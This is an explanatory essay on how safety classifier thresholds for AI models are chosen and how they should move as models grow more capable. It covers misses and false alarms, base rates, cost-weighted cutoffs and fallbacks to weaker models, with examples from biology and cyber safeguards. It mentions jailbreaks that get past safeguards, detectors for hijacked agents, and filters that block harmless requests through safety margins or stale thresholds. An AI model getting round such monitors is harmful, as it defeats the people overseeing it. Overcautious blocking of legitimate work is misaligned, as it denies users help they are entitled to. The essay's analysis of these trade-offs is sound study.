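# How safety classifier thresholds should change as AI models become more capable

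## What does a safety classifier's threshold control?

A safety classifier is an AI system, usually a small one, that runs beside a larger model. It scores users' requests or the model's answers, and can block those that might help someone do serious harm. Developers use classifiers because training the main model to decline dangerous requests has never been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Developers worry most about requests involving biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Much legitimate work in these fields resembles preparation for harm, and is usually called dual use. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

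A safety classifier will make two kinds of mistakes. A miss (a false negative, in statistics) is a harmful request that it lets through, and a false alarm (a false positive) is a harmless request that it blocks. The threshold, also called the operating point, is the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter because more requests score above it, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

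### One request through the filter

A safety classifier gives each text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles the harmful examples in the classifier's training data. A person has to choose the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a text. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a certain toxin acts on nerve cells, and the classifier scores the question 0.3. The chatbot answers if the threshold is 0.5, but the classifier blocks the question if the threshold is 0.2.

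Many classifiers also score the answer as the model writes it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) plots the score of one harmful exchange token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The score starts near zero and climbs as the request unfolds, and the monitor flags the exchange at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. A monitor that keeps scoring as the model writes can stop an answer partway through.

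The threshold doesn't determine what happens after a classifier blocks a request. The system can refuse, or it can fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic does both. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged request for offensive hacking can go to the older Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no answer from any model. A system can also check a request again before refusing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first classifier that uses little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Such a system has two thresholds, and the first can be very strict with little effect on users. Moving a classifier's threshold changes only the classifier's blocks, not the refusals that the main model makes itself. Anthropic reports both to software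 developers under the same "refusal" label, with a further field to show which classifier was responsible.

An outsider learns almost nothing from being told only that a classifier's threshold is 0.5. A score can be read as a probability only if the classifier's makers have calibrated it on traffic like the traffic it will meet. In the spam filter example on Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance that an email is spam. But a classifier trained on a fairly even mix of harmful and harmless text can give 0.5 to requests that are nearly always harmless in live use. The same threshold can also produce different results in different classifiers. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier of that name, built for reviewing logged conversations, with several rivals. At a threshold of 0.5, Iris flagged 11.6%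 of the safe requests and a competitor called Shieldstral flagged 17.4%.

### Two rates and a curve

Each threshold gives a classifier a detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests it flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests it flags. Plotting these pairs for every threshold, with the detection rate on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate on the horizontal, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Both rates run from zero, when the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, to 100%, when it is so low that the classifier flags everything. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal between those two points, and a good classifier's curve bows above it towards the top left.

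Ovalle and colleagues report two points on such a curve for Iris. When they allowed it to flag 10% of safe requests, it caught 88.6% of harmful ones; when they allowed 5%, it caught 78.6%. Their test set held 1,716 safe and 1,479 harmful requests, so lowering the limit from 10% to 5% spared about 86 safe requests and let through 148 more harmful ones. The curve doesn't show whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. A single detection rate also hides large differences between topics. With the 5% limit, Iris caught 81.5% of requests about biological weapons but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

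Theuthreshold matters most for requests that are hard to classify. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of a detector for models that take both images and text, found that several types of unsafe request stayed fairly easy to tell from safe ones across a range of thresholds. For one harder type, catching more unsafe requests increased false alarms much more sharply. The study also notes a practical advantage of the threshold: an operator can change it without retraining either the detector or the model behind it.

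### Ten million requests

Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. In practice, the base rate is low. For example, a classifier might receive 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and catch 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

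The classifier blocks about 5,095 requests, 95 of them correctly, so its precision (the share of blocks that are correct) is 1.9%. The 100 harmful requests and the 95% are illustrative assumptions, but the 0.05% is realistic because Cunningham and colleagues measured that refusal rate over a month of real traffic.

In symbols, with base rate π, detection rate D and false alarm rate F:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

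When π is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. A perfect detection rate would raise precision in the example only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold, to about one harmless request in 100,000. Axelsson made a similar point about computer security in 2000, arguing in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits a system for detecting network break-ins.

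The problem is easy to overlook because attacks are far more common in test sets than in live traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. Their own detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, meaning a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. Even with attacks at 2% of cases, two thousand times the base rate in the example above, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

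A filter can be worth using even if 98% of the requests it flags are harmless. The 5,000 false alarms here fall on one harmless request in 2,000, and the filter keeps 95 harmful requests from reaching the main model. It is therefore better than no filter if a miss does more than about 53 times the damage of a false alarm (5,000 divided by 95). That condition looks easy to meet when a miss gives real help towards a biological weapon and a false alarm means that a slightly weaker model answers a biology question. It isn't met when a miss only produces a rude poem. Developers sometimes go further and block requests that they know are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin.

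Low precision limits how a developer can fairly respond to a blocked request. In the example, about one in 54 blocked requests is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all requests. That chance of harm may be high enough to justify a fallback, but it is far too low to justify closing the user's account or calling the police.

The figure of 53 compares this setting with no filter, so it doesn't show that this setting is the best available. A slightly higher threshold might let through 2,500 more harmless requests while missing one more harmful one. The false alarm rate also depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chat messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. If a developer sets its threshold on one population and then gains a different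 set of customers, its false alarms can double even though the classifier and threshold stay the same.

### Threshold, scope and classifier quality

Suppose that a month later the filter in the example blocks about 2,600 requests instead of 5,095. Users notice that it blocks them about half as often, but they cannot tell what the developer did, and the possible explanations have very different consequences for safety.

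The developer may have raised the threshold. If so, the classifier is now at a different point on the same ROC curve, with fewer false alarms but more misses, perhaps 12 instead of 5.

Or it may have trained a better classifier, whose whole curve lies closer to the top left corner. Then false alarms can halve while misses stay at 5. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests at the 5% false alarm limit, while the rival models in the main comparison caught between 40% and 66%. A classifier's quality also affects how useful its threshold is. With 10% false alarms allowed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, nearly matched Iris, catching 87.3% against 88.6%. With 5% allowed, it caught only 46.6%. Models that reason before they give a verdict tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those extremes changes few verdicts.

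The remaining possibility is a new scope, the written definition of what the classifier is meant to block. If the old scope covered all of toxicology and the new one covers only making and spreading toxins, many more questions become permissible. The developer trains and grades the classifier against this definition, so a 95% detection rate before the change doesn't measure the same thing as a 95% rate after it. Scope can also hide false alarms. Anthropic's biology announcement defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope. By that standard, a classifier whose scope is broad enough to include a student's harmless question about viruses makes no error when it blocks the question. For weighing harms, however, a false alarm has to mean a block on any harmless request, whatever the scope covers.

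Updates often combine these changes. When Anthropic cut biology fallbacks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% in August 2026, it rewrote the scope and retrained the classifier, so no one can tell from the drop alone how many more harmful requests now get through.

### Capability levels and marginal uplift

The word "threshold" has a second use in AI safety. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes "capability thresholds" as the points at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, a model can qualify as "Critical" by being able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human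 help. A developer applies this kind of threshold to a model as a whole, whereas a classifier's threshold applies to every request. Anthropic revised its own level for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and a revision of that kind need not change how the classifier handles any request. "Capability level" is a less confusing name for such a tier. Reaching one can oblige a developer to strengthen its safeguards, but a definition like OpenAI's does not specify where on the ROC curve the classifier should then operate.

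The harm from a request that the classifier misses depends on marginal uplift, which is what the model adds to a malicious user's ability beyond the best alternative available to that user. If a textbook or a weaker model would have served the attacker equally well, the miss adds little harm, but if the model supplies a step that the attacker could not have managed otherwise, the miss may be catastrophic. Estimates of uplift therefore depend on which alternatives are counted, and these have changed. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed its strictest protections at help that went beyond what was possible without language models. By June 2026, Anthropic's proposed scale for judging jailbreaks counted other, weaker AI models among the existing tools.

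The five misses in the example could therefore be a nuisance with one model and a disaster with its successor, even though the classifier, traffic and threshold stayed the same. This greater potential harm seems to justify a stricter threshold for each more capable model. But a more capable model is also more valuable to the people whose 5,000 harmless requests the filter blocks. How far should the threshold move as capability grows, and should it always become stricter?

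## Which threshold does the least expected damage?

The answer depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let B be the loss from blocking a harmless request and H the loss from answering a harmful one, and suppose a developer puts the probability that a particular request is harmful at p. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, because the block does damage only if the request was harmless. Answering it has an expected loss of pH. Blocking is the better choice when pH exceeds (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

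p > B / (B + H)

If B = 1 and H = 999, the right-hand side is 1/1,000, so the developer should block every request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 of every 1,000 requests blocked just above that cutoff will be harmless. A developer that considers a miss this damaging should have a safety margin.

Several fields arrived at this rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) used it to decide how likely a disease must be before a doctor treats it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes the medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with the letters swapped. The usual reference in computer science is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which points out that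 a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment (which may stop further fraud) and loses $20 by annoying an honest customer. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount to a fraudster or earns 2% from an honest customer. On those figures, it should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when the chance is above about 4%. A larger payment raises the loss from either mistake, but the loss from approving fraud rises much faster, so the same fraud detector needs a lower threshold for refusing larger payments.

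### What the two losses include

B and H each measure the difference in outcome between answering a request and blocking it. Elkan warns that people often mistakenly measure different losses from different baselines. In AI safety, the likely version of this mistake is to set H equal to all the damage an attack would do, when it should measure only the marginal uplift from answering.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also describe the mistake of counting the same uncertainty twice. A safety classifier usually estimates whether a request falls within its scope, not whether an attack will follow. Most people who ask a forbidden question will never attack anyone, and most who try will fail. If p is the probability that a request is in scope, H must be the average loss over all in-scope requests. For example, if one such request in 10,000 leads to an attack with a loss of 9.99 million, H is 999. But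 if p is the probability of an attack, H is the full 9.99 million. Using 999 in that case would count the low chance of an attack twice and make the filter far too loose.

If honest users lose nothing when the developer blocks some kind of request, B is zero and so is the cutoff. The developer should then block every such request, however trustworthy the user seems.

### From a probability to a score

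Classifiers produce scores, so the rule needs translating. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a request is harmful after seeing its score are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how common that score is among harmful requests divided by how common it is among harmless ones. With base rate π, the developer should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(B / H) × (1 − π) / π

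In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million requests were harmful. With H = 999, the cutoff is (1/999) × 99,999, or about 100. A score therefore has to be about 100 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones before blocking is worthwhile. The cutoff is this high, even though a miss does 999 times as much damage as a false alarm, because harmful requests are so rare.

A monitor can need much weaker evidence to flag an output even when the costs of a miss and a false alarm are closer together. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) considers a system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes confuses two people's names. He assumes that a missed error costs $50, that checking a correct draft costs $0.42, and that 2% of drafts contain an error. A miss is only 119 times as costly as a false alarm. But these figures give a likelihood-ratio cutoff of about 0.4, so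 the monitor should flag some drafts whose scores are more typical of correct drafts than of faulty ones.

The rule can also be read off the ROC curve. If D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the expected loss per request is

π(1 − D)H + (1 − π)FB

A slightly lower threshold raises both D and F. The change is worth making as long as πH times the rise in D exceeds (1 − π)B times the rise in F. At the best threshold the two are equal, so the slope of the curve there is (B/H) × (1 − π)/π, which is also the likelihood-ratio cutoff. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this result in 1954 as part of signal detection theory, the study of detecting signals in noise. According to a 2021 history in Acoustics Today, the theory came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Green and Swets made it standard in psychology with their 1966 textbook. In *Psychological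 Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan complained that the formula was "little known or used" by people who make diagnoses professionally.

Under the slope condition, the filter should be tightened until catching one more harmful request means blocking H/B more harmless ones. The table applies this to the 10 million requests, with B = 1. Its looser filter is the one from the previous section, which blocks 2,500 fewer harmless requests but misses one more harmful one.

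| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total loss if H = 999 | Total loss if H = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 500,000 |
| Looser filter | 6 | 2,500 | 8,494 | 32,500 |
| Stricter filter | 5 | 5,000 | 9,995 | 30,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,999,900 | 9,999,900 | 9,999,900 |

Either filter is far better than none. The stricter one is the better of the two only if a miss does more damage than 2,500 false alarms.

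### Capping an error rate

Nobody knows what H is for a biological weapon, even to within a factor of ten. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed an alternative that seems to avoid this problem, which is to set a maximum for one error rate and make the other as low as possible. They proved that the best way to do this is also to apply a cutoff to the likelihood ratio, so the two approaches differ only in how they choose the cutoff.

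A developer can cap either rate. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) cap misses. Their filter is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to block or allow each text. It gives no score, so they search for the instructions that let through the most harmless text while keeping the share of missed attacks under a limit. On one set of attacks hidden in documents, a version using GPT-5.4-mini let through 89% of harmless texts with a 30% limit on misses, 85% with a 20% limit and 78% with a 10% limit.

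An advantage of caps is that a developer can measure an error rate on a test set, publish it and invite an auditor to check it. The developer does not need to put a number on the harm from a catastrophe or know the base rate, which is hard to estimate when most attackers hide what they are doing.

But a strict cap can be hard to verify. To be 90% confident that a filter misses fewer than 10% of attacks, a developer has to test it on 22 independent examples without a miss. A 1% cap requires 230 examples, and a 0.1% cap requires about 2,300. A cap may also be impossible to meet. In four of twelve settings, the simpler of two methods Jawad and colleagues tested found no instructions it could certify. Their guarantee also no longer holds if the mix of attacks changes or attackers adapt to the filter.

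The more basic objection is that a cap on false alarms still implies a judgment about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, but leaves it unstated. For a given base rate, the slope at each point on the ROC curve determines the one ratio of these harms for which that point is the best choice. In Ovalle and colleagues' results for Iris, raising the limit on false alarms from 5% to 10% increased detection by 10 percentage points. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a developer that stays at 5% is acting as if a miss is less than about 50,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. On the study's own test set, where almost half the requests were harmful, the same choice would imply that a miss is less than 0.6 times as harmful. The implied limits on the relative harm of a miss differ by a factor of more than 80,000 under the same cap.

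The relative weight a cap implies for misses and false alarms also changes over time. If a developer with a fixed cap on false alarms trains a better classifier, the whole improvement goes toward catching more harmful requests, even if users would have gained more from fewer blocks. With a fixed cap on misses, the whole improvement goes toward reducing false alarms. And if H rises because the model behind the filter has become more capable, neither cap changes unless someone changes it. A cap is a reasonable way to state a commitment, but a developer should work out the relative weight it implies and ask whether anyone would defend it.

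### Fallback as a third action

So far the developer has had to choose between a full answer and none. Falling back to a weaker model softens both mistakes. Suppose the weaker model keeps 80% of the benefit to an honest user and gives an attacker 10% of the harm. These shares are invented, but they make the effect easy to see. Falling back on a harmless request now loses 0.2B instead of B. Falling back on a harmful one prevents 0.9H instead of all of H. The developer should fall back instead of giving the full answer when

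p > 0.2B / (0.2B + 0.9H)

With B = 1 and H = 999, the cutoff is 0.2/(0.2 + 899.1), or about 0.02%. It was 0.1% when refusal was the only alternative to answering, so a milder alternative justifies a filter four to five times as strict.

Another cutoff determines when to refuse altogether. Compared with falling back, refusing takes the remaining 0.8B from an honest user and prevents the remaining 0.1H of harm, so refusing is better when p exceeds 0.8/(0.8 + 99.9), or about 0.8%. The developer should therefore answer in full below 0.02%, fall back between 0.02% and 0.8%, and refuse above that. With the fallback available, the developer gives fewer full answers but also refuses fewer requests. For example, a request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful used to be refused and now gets the weaker model's answer.

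Falling back to a weaker model is useful only if that model keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. If it kept 80% of both, the cutoffs for falling back and for refusing would both be 0.1% again, so there would be no range of probabilities in which falling back was the best choice. A developer that wants to use an older model as a fallback should therefore check how much it still helps an attacker, as well as whether users are happy with it.

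Pauker and Kassirer's doctor, when a diagnostic test is available, should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without testing above a higher one, and test only in between. A safety filter's equivalent of the test is a second, stronger classifier or a human reviewer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out when a language model should hand a decision to a person. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as taking up the person's time, the model should hand over whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. Their formula assumes that every handover is an equal burden and that the person makes no mistakes. Neither assumption would hold for reviewers working through about 5,095 alerts, of which 95 were real.

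### When the score is not a probability

A developer can't apply a cutoff of 0.1% directly to a score unless the score is calibrated, meaning that about 0.1% of requests with a score of 0.001 are harmful. With a cutoff this low, a developer whose classifier overstates every probability by just 0.1 percentage points will block every request. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove, for their own version of the problem, that the expected loss rises with the size of any constant bias, whether upward or downward.

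The bias that comes from training on too many harmful examples is easy to correct with Elkan's formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. If a classifier is well calibrated on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, then in traffic where one request in 100,000 is harmful, its score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.001%, and its score of 0.99 to about 0.1%. So the developer that wants to block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful should set this classifier's threshold at 0.99, even though that looks extremely lenient. The correction is valid only when nothing besides the base rate has changed. It can be badly wrong if real attackers write differently from the people who wrote the training examples.

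Other kinds of miscalibration have no correction formula, but a developer can often work around them. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. The developer can then test different thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Munigety did this for his customer-service monitor and chose a threshold of 15, which is a level of activity inside the model, not a probability. Under his assumed costs, the monitor cut the expected loss from $1,000 to about $9 per 1,000 messages. A developer doing the same for a safety classifier first has to reweight the test set to match the real base rate of attacks. Otherwise, if half the test examples are attacks, the developer will choose a threshold as if half of real messages were attacks.

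In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found this problem in medical advice. They asked language models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. Most of the models were poorly calibrated but ranked patients well. On the main set of cases, a true emergency scored higher than a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that a threshold chosen from clinician-reviewed cases can make up for systematic miscalibration, as long as the ranking remains informative and the relation between scores and outcomes is stable.

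The study by Yamin and colleagues also shows that a model can miss many emergencies when nobody chooses its threshold. Earlier research had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of other cases. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind it, could distinguish emergencies from other cases much better than those results suggest. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They couldn't test the service itself, and the threshold didn't explain all of its poor results, but much of the problem seems to have been an unstated threshold that weighed against sending people to hospital.

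A developer who uses a language model as a safety filter and tells it only to block harmful requests also accepts a hidden cost ratio. That ratio is hard to guess, because neither a model's size nor its design predicted its cutoff in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments. GPT-5-nano tended to hand a decision to a person when it was less than about 91% likely to be right, while the larger GPT-5-mini tended to do so only below about 53%.

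A carefully chosen threshold can go out of date when someone retrains the classifier. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that predicts whether a simulated robot's push will end in an accident. The robot goes ahead only if the predicted risk is at most 23%. The model was accurate at first, and wrongly stopped 1.7% of pushes. Shi and colleagues then trained it further on comparisons between outcomes, a popular method that rewards a model for preferring the more realistic of two descriptions. The model's risk estimates rose, and with the old threshold it wrongly stopped about 13% of pushes. The training had preserved the ranking of pushes by risk, so raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% recovered the lost value. But finding the new threshold required data on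 what really happened, which the comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

That experiment used a single small model and one simulated task, so the effect may differ in size for safety classifiers. The mechanism should still apply, because it requires only that retraining shifts the scores. The shift also sometimes helped. When Shi and colleagues made the penalty for accidents much larger, the inflated estimates gave better results than a more accurate training method, because they acted as an accidental safety margin. A developer could end up with a similar margin by mistake and never notice, because an overcautious filter with an old threshold looks much like one made cautious on purpose.

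### When the best filter blocks everything

The classifier limits how much any threshold can reduce expected damage. A National Academies text on medical testing gives the example of a patient whose chance of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat the patient at 76%, the test is pointless, because neither result would change the decision.

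The same can happen with a safety filter. Suppose that in some area of virology one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a miss there does 10,000 times as much damage as a false alarm. The break-even probability is then about 0.01%, and the average request's probability of being harmful, 0.1%, is ten times that. The developer should therefore block by default and answer only when a request's score is at least ten times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones. If a weak classifier's most reassuring score is only four times as common among harmless requests, even a request with that score has a 0.025% chance of being harmful, which is still too high. The best threshold is then zero, so every request is blocked whatever its score. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, this is the region in which the doctor treats without testing.

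When H is very large and the classifier is poor, the best point on the ROC curve under this rule is the top right corner, where the filter blocks every request, harmful or harmless. For a single subject, that means closing the subject to the public. If the same is true of most of what a model can do, it means not releasing the model.

A better classifier can let the developer answer virology requests again. If half of all harmless virology requests received scores 100 times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones, a request with such a score would have only a 0.001% chance of being harmful. The developer could then answer every request that scored this way, which the weak classifier would not allow at any threshold. A developer whose best threshold is close to zero therefore has more to gain from improving the classifier, checking who its users are or narrowing what the model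 can do than from tuning the threshold further.

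## How should the threshold move when a model becomes more capable?

A more capable model increases both the harm from a miss and the benefit a harmless user loses to a false alarm. The best threshold depends on the ratio of that harm to that benefit, so it should fall only if the harm grows faster.

If B(c) and H(c) are the two losses for a model of capability c, the threshold becomes

B(c) / (B(c) + H(c)) = 1 / (1 + H(c)/B(c))

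As c rises, the threshold falls only if H grows by a larger percentage than B. If both double, the threshold stays the same. If B grows by a larger percentage, the more capable model should have the looser filter.

In the earlier example, B = 1 and H = 999 gave a threshold of 0.1%. Suppose a new model multiplies the harm from a miss by ten and doubles the benefit to harmless users. Then B = 2 and H = 9,990, and the threshold is 2/9,992, or about 0.02%. When thresholds are this small, you can approximate the new one by multiplying the old threshold by the growth in benefit and dividing by the growth in harm (0.1% × 2/10 = 0.02%). A developer that counted the extra harm but forgot the extra benefit would choose 0.01% and block many requests that were worth answering.

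Classifier mistakes also matter more as a model becomes more capable, even when the threshold doesn't move. If B and H both grow tenfold, each mistake does ten times as much damage, so improving the classifier is worth ten times as much.

In computer security, both losses grew in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave a model its "Critical" cyber rating for the first time. During testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into a working attack. Defenders want the same skill so they can fix such flaws first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from strengthening their defences. The company had tightened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, and expected Astra's to cause more friction than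 it ultimately wanted. Anthropic likewise gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its earlier models. Both decisions make sense if harm is growing faster than benefit, but neither company backed its decision with an estimate of the two growth rates.

Harm may also grow in jumps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into tiers of biological and chemical risk. A model in the lowest tier offers little beyond a search engine, or modest help to experts. A middle-tier model lets a person with basic training create a known threat, and a top-tier model can help an expert create a new one. A model could become much better at biology within the lowest tier while H barely changed. H could then jump when a later model supplied the last step that novices had been missing. The benefit to students and researchers probably rises more steadily. If so, the best threshold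 for biology could rise gradually over several releases and then drop sharply.

### When a rival offers the same help

H measures marginal uplift, so it can change when another company releases a model. Developers already define dangerous capability by marginal uplift. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that published policies usually test whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise obtain or use biological threats, "compared to other available resources".

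Suppose a freely available rival model gives an attacker 95% of the harmful help the new model offers. Answering the attacker now adds only 5% of 9,990, or 499.5. With B still at 2, the threshold rises to about 0.4%, which is twenty times looser than before and looser than the threshold for the older, weaker model.

But harmless users can switch to the rival too. If switching loses them only 5% of the benefit, B falls from 2 to 0.1 and the threshold returns to 0.02%. The table shows how much the threshold depends on which alternatives the developer counts.

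| | Counting all the harm | Counting only harm beyond the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all the benefit | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Counting only benefit beyond the rival's | 0.001% | 0.02% |

The top right and bottom left cells differ by a factor of about 400. Both make the mistake of assuming that one kind of user would otherwise turn to the rival while the other kind would have nothing. The top right mistake is the one to watch for because it suits a company's interests. When a blocked customer leaves for a competitor, the company loses the whole sale, but the customer loses only 5% of the benefit. A company that counts its lost revenue as the cost of a false alarm, while noting that attackers can go elsewhere, will set the filter much too loose.

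A rival's release justifies loosening a filter only if attackers can switch to the rival more easily than harmless users can. That may well be true in some trades. A hospital's data rules, for example, may forbid it to send records to a service it has not vetted, while a criminal has no such rules. If harmless users would lose half the benefit by switching, B is 1 and the threshold is 0.2%. If attackers find switching hard instead, the threshold should fall below 0.02%. Whatever happens to the threshold, each mistake does less harm once the rival is available.

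### When a better model attracts more attackers

Greater capability can also change the right threshold by raising the base rate of harmful requests. A model that is good at breaking into computers may attract people who would not have used its predecessor. In the earlier example, blocking was worthwhile only if a score was at least about 100 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If the number of harmful requests triples and nothing else changes, that cutoff falls to about 33 times.

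The developer's tolerance for risk has not changed here, so it should still block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But a score that used to indicate a 0.05% chance now indicates about 0.15%, so requests with that score should now be blocked. A developer that keeps the old score cutoff accepts about three times the risk it intended.

The two effects multiply. With B = 2 and H = 9,990, the cutoff is about 20 at the old base rate and about 7 at the new one. The change in how much harm errors do and the influx of attackers together make the filter act on evidence about fifteen times weaker than before.

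The base rate can fall as well as rise. It stays the same if attackers and harmless traffic both triple, and it falls if a popular new model attracts honest users faster than attackers. The new attackers may also do less harm on average. When the base rate π is tiny, the cutoff is close to B/(πH), so it depends on the base rate multiplied by H, the average harm from a miss. If the base rate triples but the new attackers are so inept that the average harm falls by two-thirds, the cutoff stays about the same. Developers should therefore re-estimate both figures after a launch, because more attempted misuse doesn't always call for a stricter filter.

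### The same flaw in 2021 and 2026

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, logging software that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In July 2026, Anthropic used it to illustrate a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last.

In the illustration, someone uses a jailbreak to make a model find Log4Shell. The jailbreak counts as serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool can find the flaw, but scores zero today, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a developer can't judge the harm from the model's output alone.

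The scale measures only the attacker's side, however. In December 2021, a defender who found Log4Shell before anyone else could have prevented enormous damage. B and H were both high then and are both low now, so the scale can't show whether the best threshold for such requests has risen or fallen. Log4Shell is also less dangerous today because administrators have had years to fix their systems. Better defences are a sounder reason to loosen a filter than a rival's release, because they reduce the harm from a miss without giving harmless users a substitute. A student who wants to know how Log4Shell worked still loses as much from a blocked answer as before the fixes.

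Anthropic also applied the moving baseline to Fable 5's filter. It aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, which it called "high-uplift" vulnerability finding. It classed searches for flaws that other models or tools can already find as lower risk, but still blocked a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The filter's scope therefore depends on competitors' models. If several of them matched Fable 5's ability to find flaws, a whole class of requests would move to the lower-risk category without any change in Fable 5.

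The reasoning behind the rule is incomplete, because if only Fable 5 can find a flaw, only Fable 5 can help a defender fix it. Blocking these requests is right only if attackers gain more than defenders from being first. Anthropic endorsed the security profession's view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The rule can still be right, since an attacker can use a new flaw on the day he finds it, while a defender has to write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. Once many models can find the flaw, blocking Fable 5 no longer denies attackers a head start. But this argument depends on software being slow to fix, which could change if AI made fixing much faster.

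The rule is also hard to apply. A request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether the flaw is trivial or one that only a leading expert could have found. The filter may have to classify the answer as the model writes it, which requires up-to-date information about what flaws rival models can find.

### Different thresholds for different tasks

If the ratio of harm to benefit sets the threshold, the same improvement in a model can justify a stricter filter for some tasks and a looser one for others. The categories Anthropic used for Fable 5 reflect this. It prohibited ransomware and most other malware development outright because they offer far more to attackers than to defenders. It also blocked exploit writing and simulated break-ins, which security professionals do every day, but only until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust. It meant to allow patching,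 debugging and reverse-engineering malware.

The growth rates in the next table are invented, and every task starts at 0.1% so that only growth makes a difference.

| Task | Growth in harm | Growth in benefit | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing ransomware | 10 times | none | 0.01% |
| Writing exploits | 10 times | 2 times | 0.02% |
| Finding flaws | 10 times | 10 times | 0.1% |
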